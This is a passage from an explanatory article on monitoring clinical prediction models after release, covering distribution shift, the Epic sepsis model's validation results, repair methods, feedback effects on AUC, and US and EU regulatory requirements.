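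If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the guessing rate is the share of the other 400 that they answer wrongly instead of leaving unanswered. A model with a 59% guessing rate would give 236 wrong answers, so 72% of its answers would be right. A model with a 4% rate would give 16 wrong answers, so 97% would be right.

Anyone who relies on a model to decline questions it can't answer should check this rate as well as its accuracy, preferably on questions from their own field. A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. A model can also have a high rate and still know a lot, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the second-highest accuracy on the same test.

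### Watching for change before outcomes are known

Staff can spot some signs of change immediately by tracking the system's inputs, how often it raises an alert or abstains, and how often experts disagree with it. For instance, a sudden jump in missing blood tests may mean that a laboratory has changed its software.

Charts that each track a single quantity can miss a serious change. At both imaginary hospitals, half the patients have a shadow on the lungs and half go through the portable scanner, so the model calls half of them ill. Charts of all three figures would stay flat after a move from A to B, even though the share of patients with both a shadow and a portable scan would change. Staff would notice only if they tracked that share or compared the model's answers with an expert's.

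Charts can also show a large change that does no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies AI models for tables of data, explains why. If the right answer for each kind of case stays the same, accuracy changes only when the kinds of case that the model gets wrong become more or less common. For example, if a model makes mistakes only on patients over 80, an influx of patients in their twenties might set off a shift alarm without adding any mistakes. A small rise in patients over 80 could do harm without setting it off. The paper reports four datasets in which the mix of cases changed a lot but accuracy barely changed. It recommends using one measure to detect a shift and another to judge whether it is harmful.

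Only outcomes can confirm how accurate a system is, and they may arrive late. A clinic that predicts 30-day survival for 100 patients a day will have made 3,000 predictions before it can check the first one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well the system predicts an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival, as an early warning. This check will miss a change that affects only later deaths.

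Other outcomes are never recorded. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counted as not having it, and if the model missed the case too, its prediction would look correct in the records.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not promptly given antibiotics by their doctors.

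Much of the gap may come from Epic and the Michigan researchers defining sepsis differently. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a cue. A model built this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor.

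The results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated an average AUC of 0.65 and attributed almost none of the variation between sites to chance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

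Then the pandemic changed who was in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so they had fewer healthier patients, but that can explain only part of the rise in the share. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%.

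The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been false alarms or correct warnings about very sick people. Either way, there were too many for the staff to handle. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The complaints in effect served as monitoring, and this worked because someone had the authority to act on them.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could miss many more cases than intended. Even with locally chosen thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients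 flagged had sepsis.

Epic replied that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair point about the current product, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

### Matching the repair to the cause

When a system's accuracy falls, the right repair depends on what has changed. In Butler and colleagues' example of two hospitals with different monitors, reweighting failed because the same reading meant a different risk at each hospital. Suppose that at the first hospital, 10% of patients with a heart-rate reading of 100 develop sepsis, as do 20% of those with a reading of 110, and that the second hospital's monitors read 10 beats too high. A patient at the second hospital with a reading of 110 has a true rate of 100 and a risk of 10%,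 but the model predicts 20%.

Reweighting means retraining the model while counting some of the old patients more heavily, so that the old data resemble the new. But 20% of the first hospital's patients with a reading of 110 developed sepsis, however heavily the analysts count them, so the retrained model will still predict 20% for that reading. Subtracting 10 from each of the second hospital's readings solves the problem.

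If the patients' hearts really were beating faster, subtracting 10 would hide real illness. Staff can find out which explanation is correct by measuring the same few patients on both kinds of monitor.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* sets out the two conditions under which reweighting works. Cases with the same data must have the same chance of each outcome in both places, and the old data must include every kind of case that occurs in the new place. The monitors violate the first condition, and a new disease violates the second because analysts can't give more weight to patients who aren't in the old data.

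A change in the base rate has a simpler remedy, provided that the disease looks the same in both places:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new place / odds of disease in the old place)

Suppose 20% of patients had the disease where developers built the model, and 5% have it at the new hospital. The odds of disease are then 0.25 at the original site and 0.053 at the new one. If the model gives a patient a 50% risk, that patient's odds are 1 by the original site's rates and 1 × 0.053/0.25 = 0.21 by the new hospital's, which is a risk of 17%.

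A model that relies on a shortcut needs a different repair. Butler and colleagues discuss skin-cancer models that rely on the marks dermatologists draw around suspicious spots. Developers can remove the marks from the training images, or train on images from several clinics with different habits. But removing such cues can reduce accuracy. Lasko and colleagues point out that human experts use them too. For example, a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why. They warn that removing all cues that vary between sites could be disastrous for performance if most cues in medical records do.

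Retraining on the new hospital's data doesn't require diagnosing the cause, but it needs enough recorded outcomes and may fix the problem only at that hospital. Lasko and colleagues describe models that recovered their accuracy at a second site after retraining there, but then performed close to randomly at a third.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Checking predictions against outcomes becomes misleading once people act on the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will live longer. But fast-growing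 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

The table puts invented numbers on this example, with 100 patients in each group.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

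Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, yet the model's measured accuracy improves because the patients it predicted would die sooner now do so more often. Someone who monitored only the AUC would think the model was a success.

Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because doctors act on its predictions and save patients. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as high-risk, of whom 40 would die, and 100 as low-risk, of whom 10 would die. Its AUC is 0.70. If doctors respond to the flags with a treatment that saves 20 of the 40, the AUC drops to 0.60. If a hospital withdrew the model because of this drop, 20 more of every 200 similar patients would die.

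Calibration has the same problem. If a model correctly gave a group of patients a 40% risk, and its warnings led to effective treatment, fewer than 40% of the group will have the bad outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved treatment. Either nobody's treatment changed, or treatment changed only where the change didn't affect outcomes.

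These results assume a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the examples are enough to show that a stable AUC doesn't prove a model is safe.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses ways to measure accuracy despite this feedback. A hospital could hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients, which gives a clean measurement but becomes hard to justify once doctors depend on the model. It could instead track patients' health, but that may change for reasons unrelated to the model.

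Their own method estimates how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adds them back to the observed total. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 20 of them have the bad outcome. If the extra treatment prevented another 20, then 40 of the 100 flags were correct. The method worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and hidden differences between treated and untreated patients could bias that estimate.

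The most convincing way to test whether a model helps is to give it to some randomly chosen doctors or wards and not to others, then compare how their patients do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of trial because it measures patients' outcomes directly and doesn't rely on the model's accuracy.

### What regulators require

US rules now make it easier to repair a medical AI system after its release. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer that describes its intended updates when it first applies for approval can later make them without a new application for each one. This suits changes the manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on data from a new scanner. Other modifications may still need a new application.

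The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA lists it among guidance to finalise. Monitoring plans have been rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research that found them for only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models in healthcare.

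In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting and reviewing evidence on how their devices perform in use. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical ones. Like the US approach, it allows manufacturers to make changes without a new assessment if they specified those changes in advance. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect for medical devices in December 2026.

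A manufacturer could monitor accuracy carefully and still miss the kind of harm in the radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore criticize the FDA's guiding principles and a European Medicines Agency paper on AI in drug development and use for focusing on predictive performance. They suggest that regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well.
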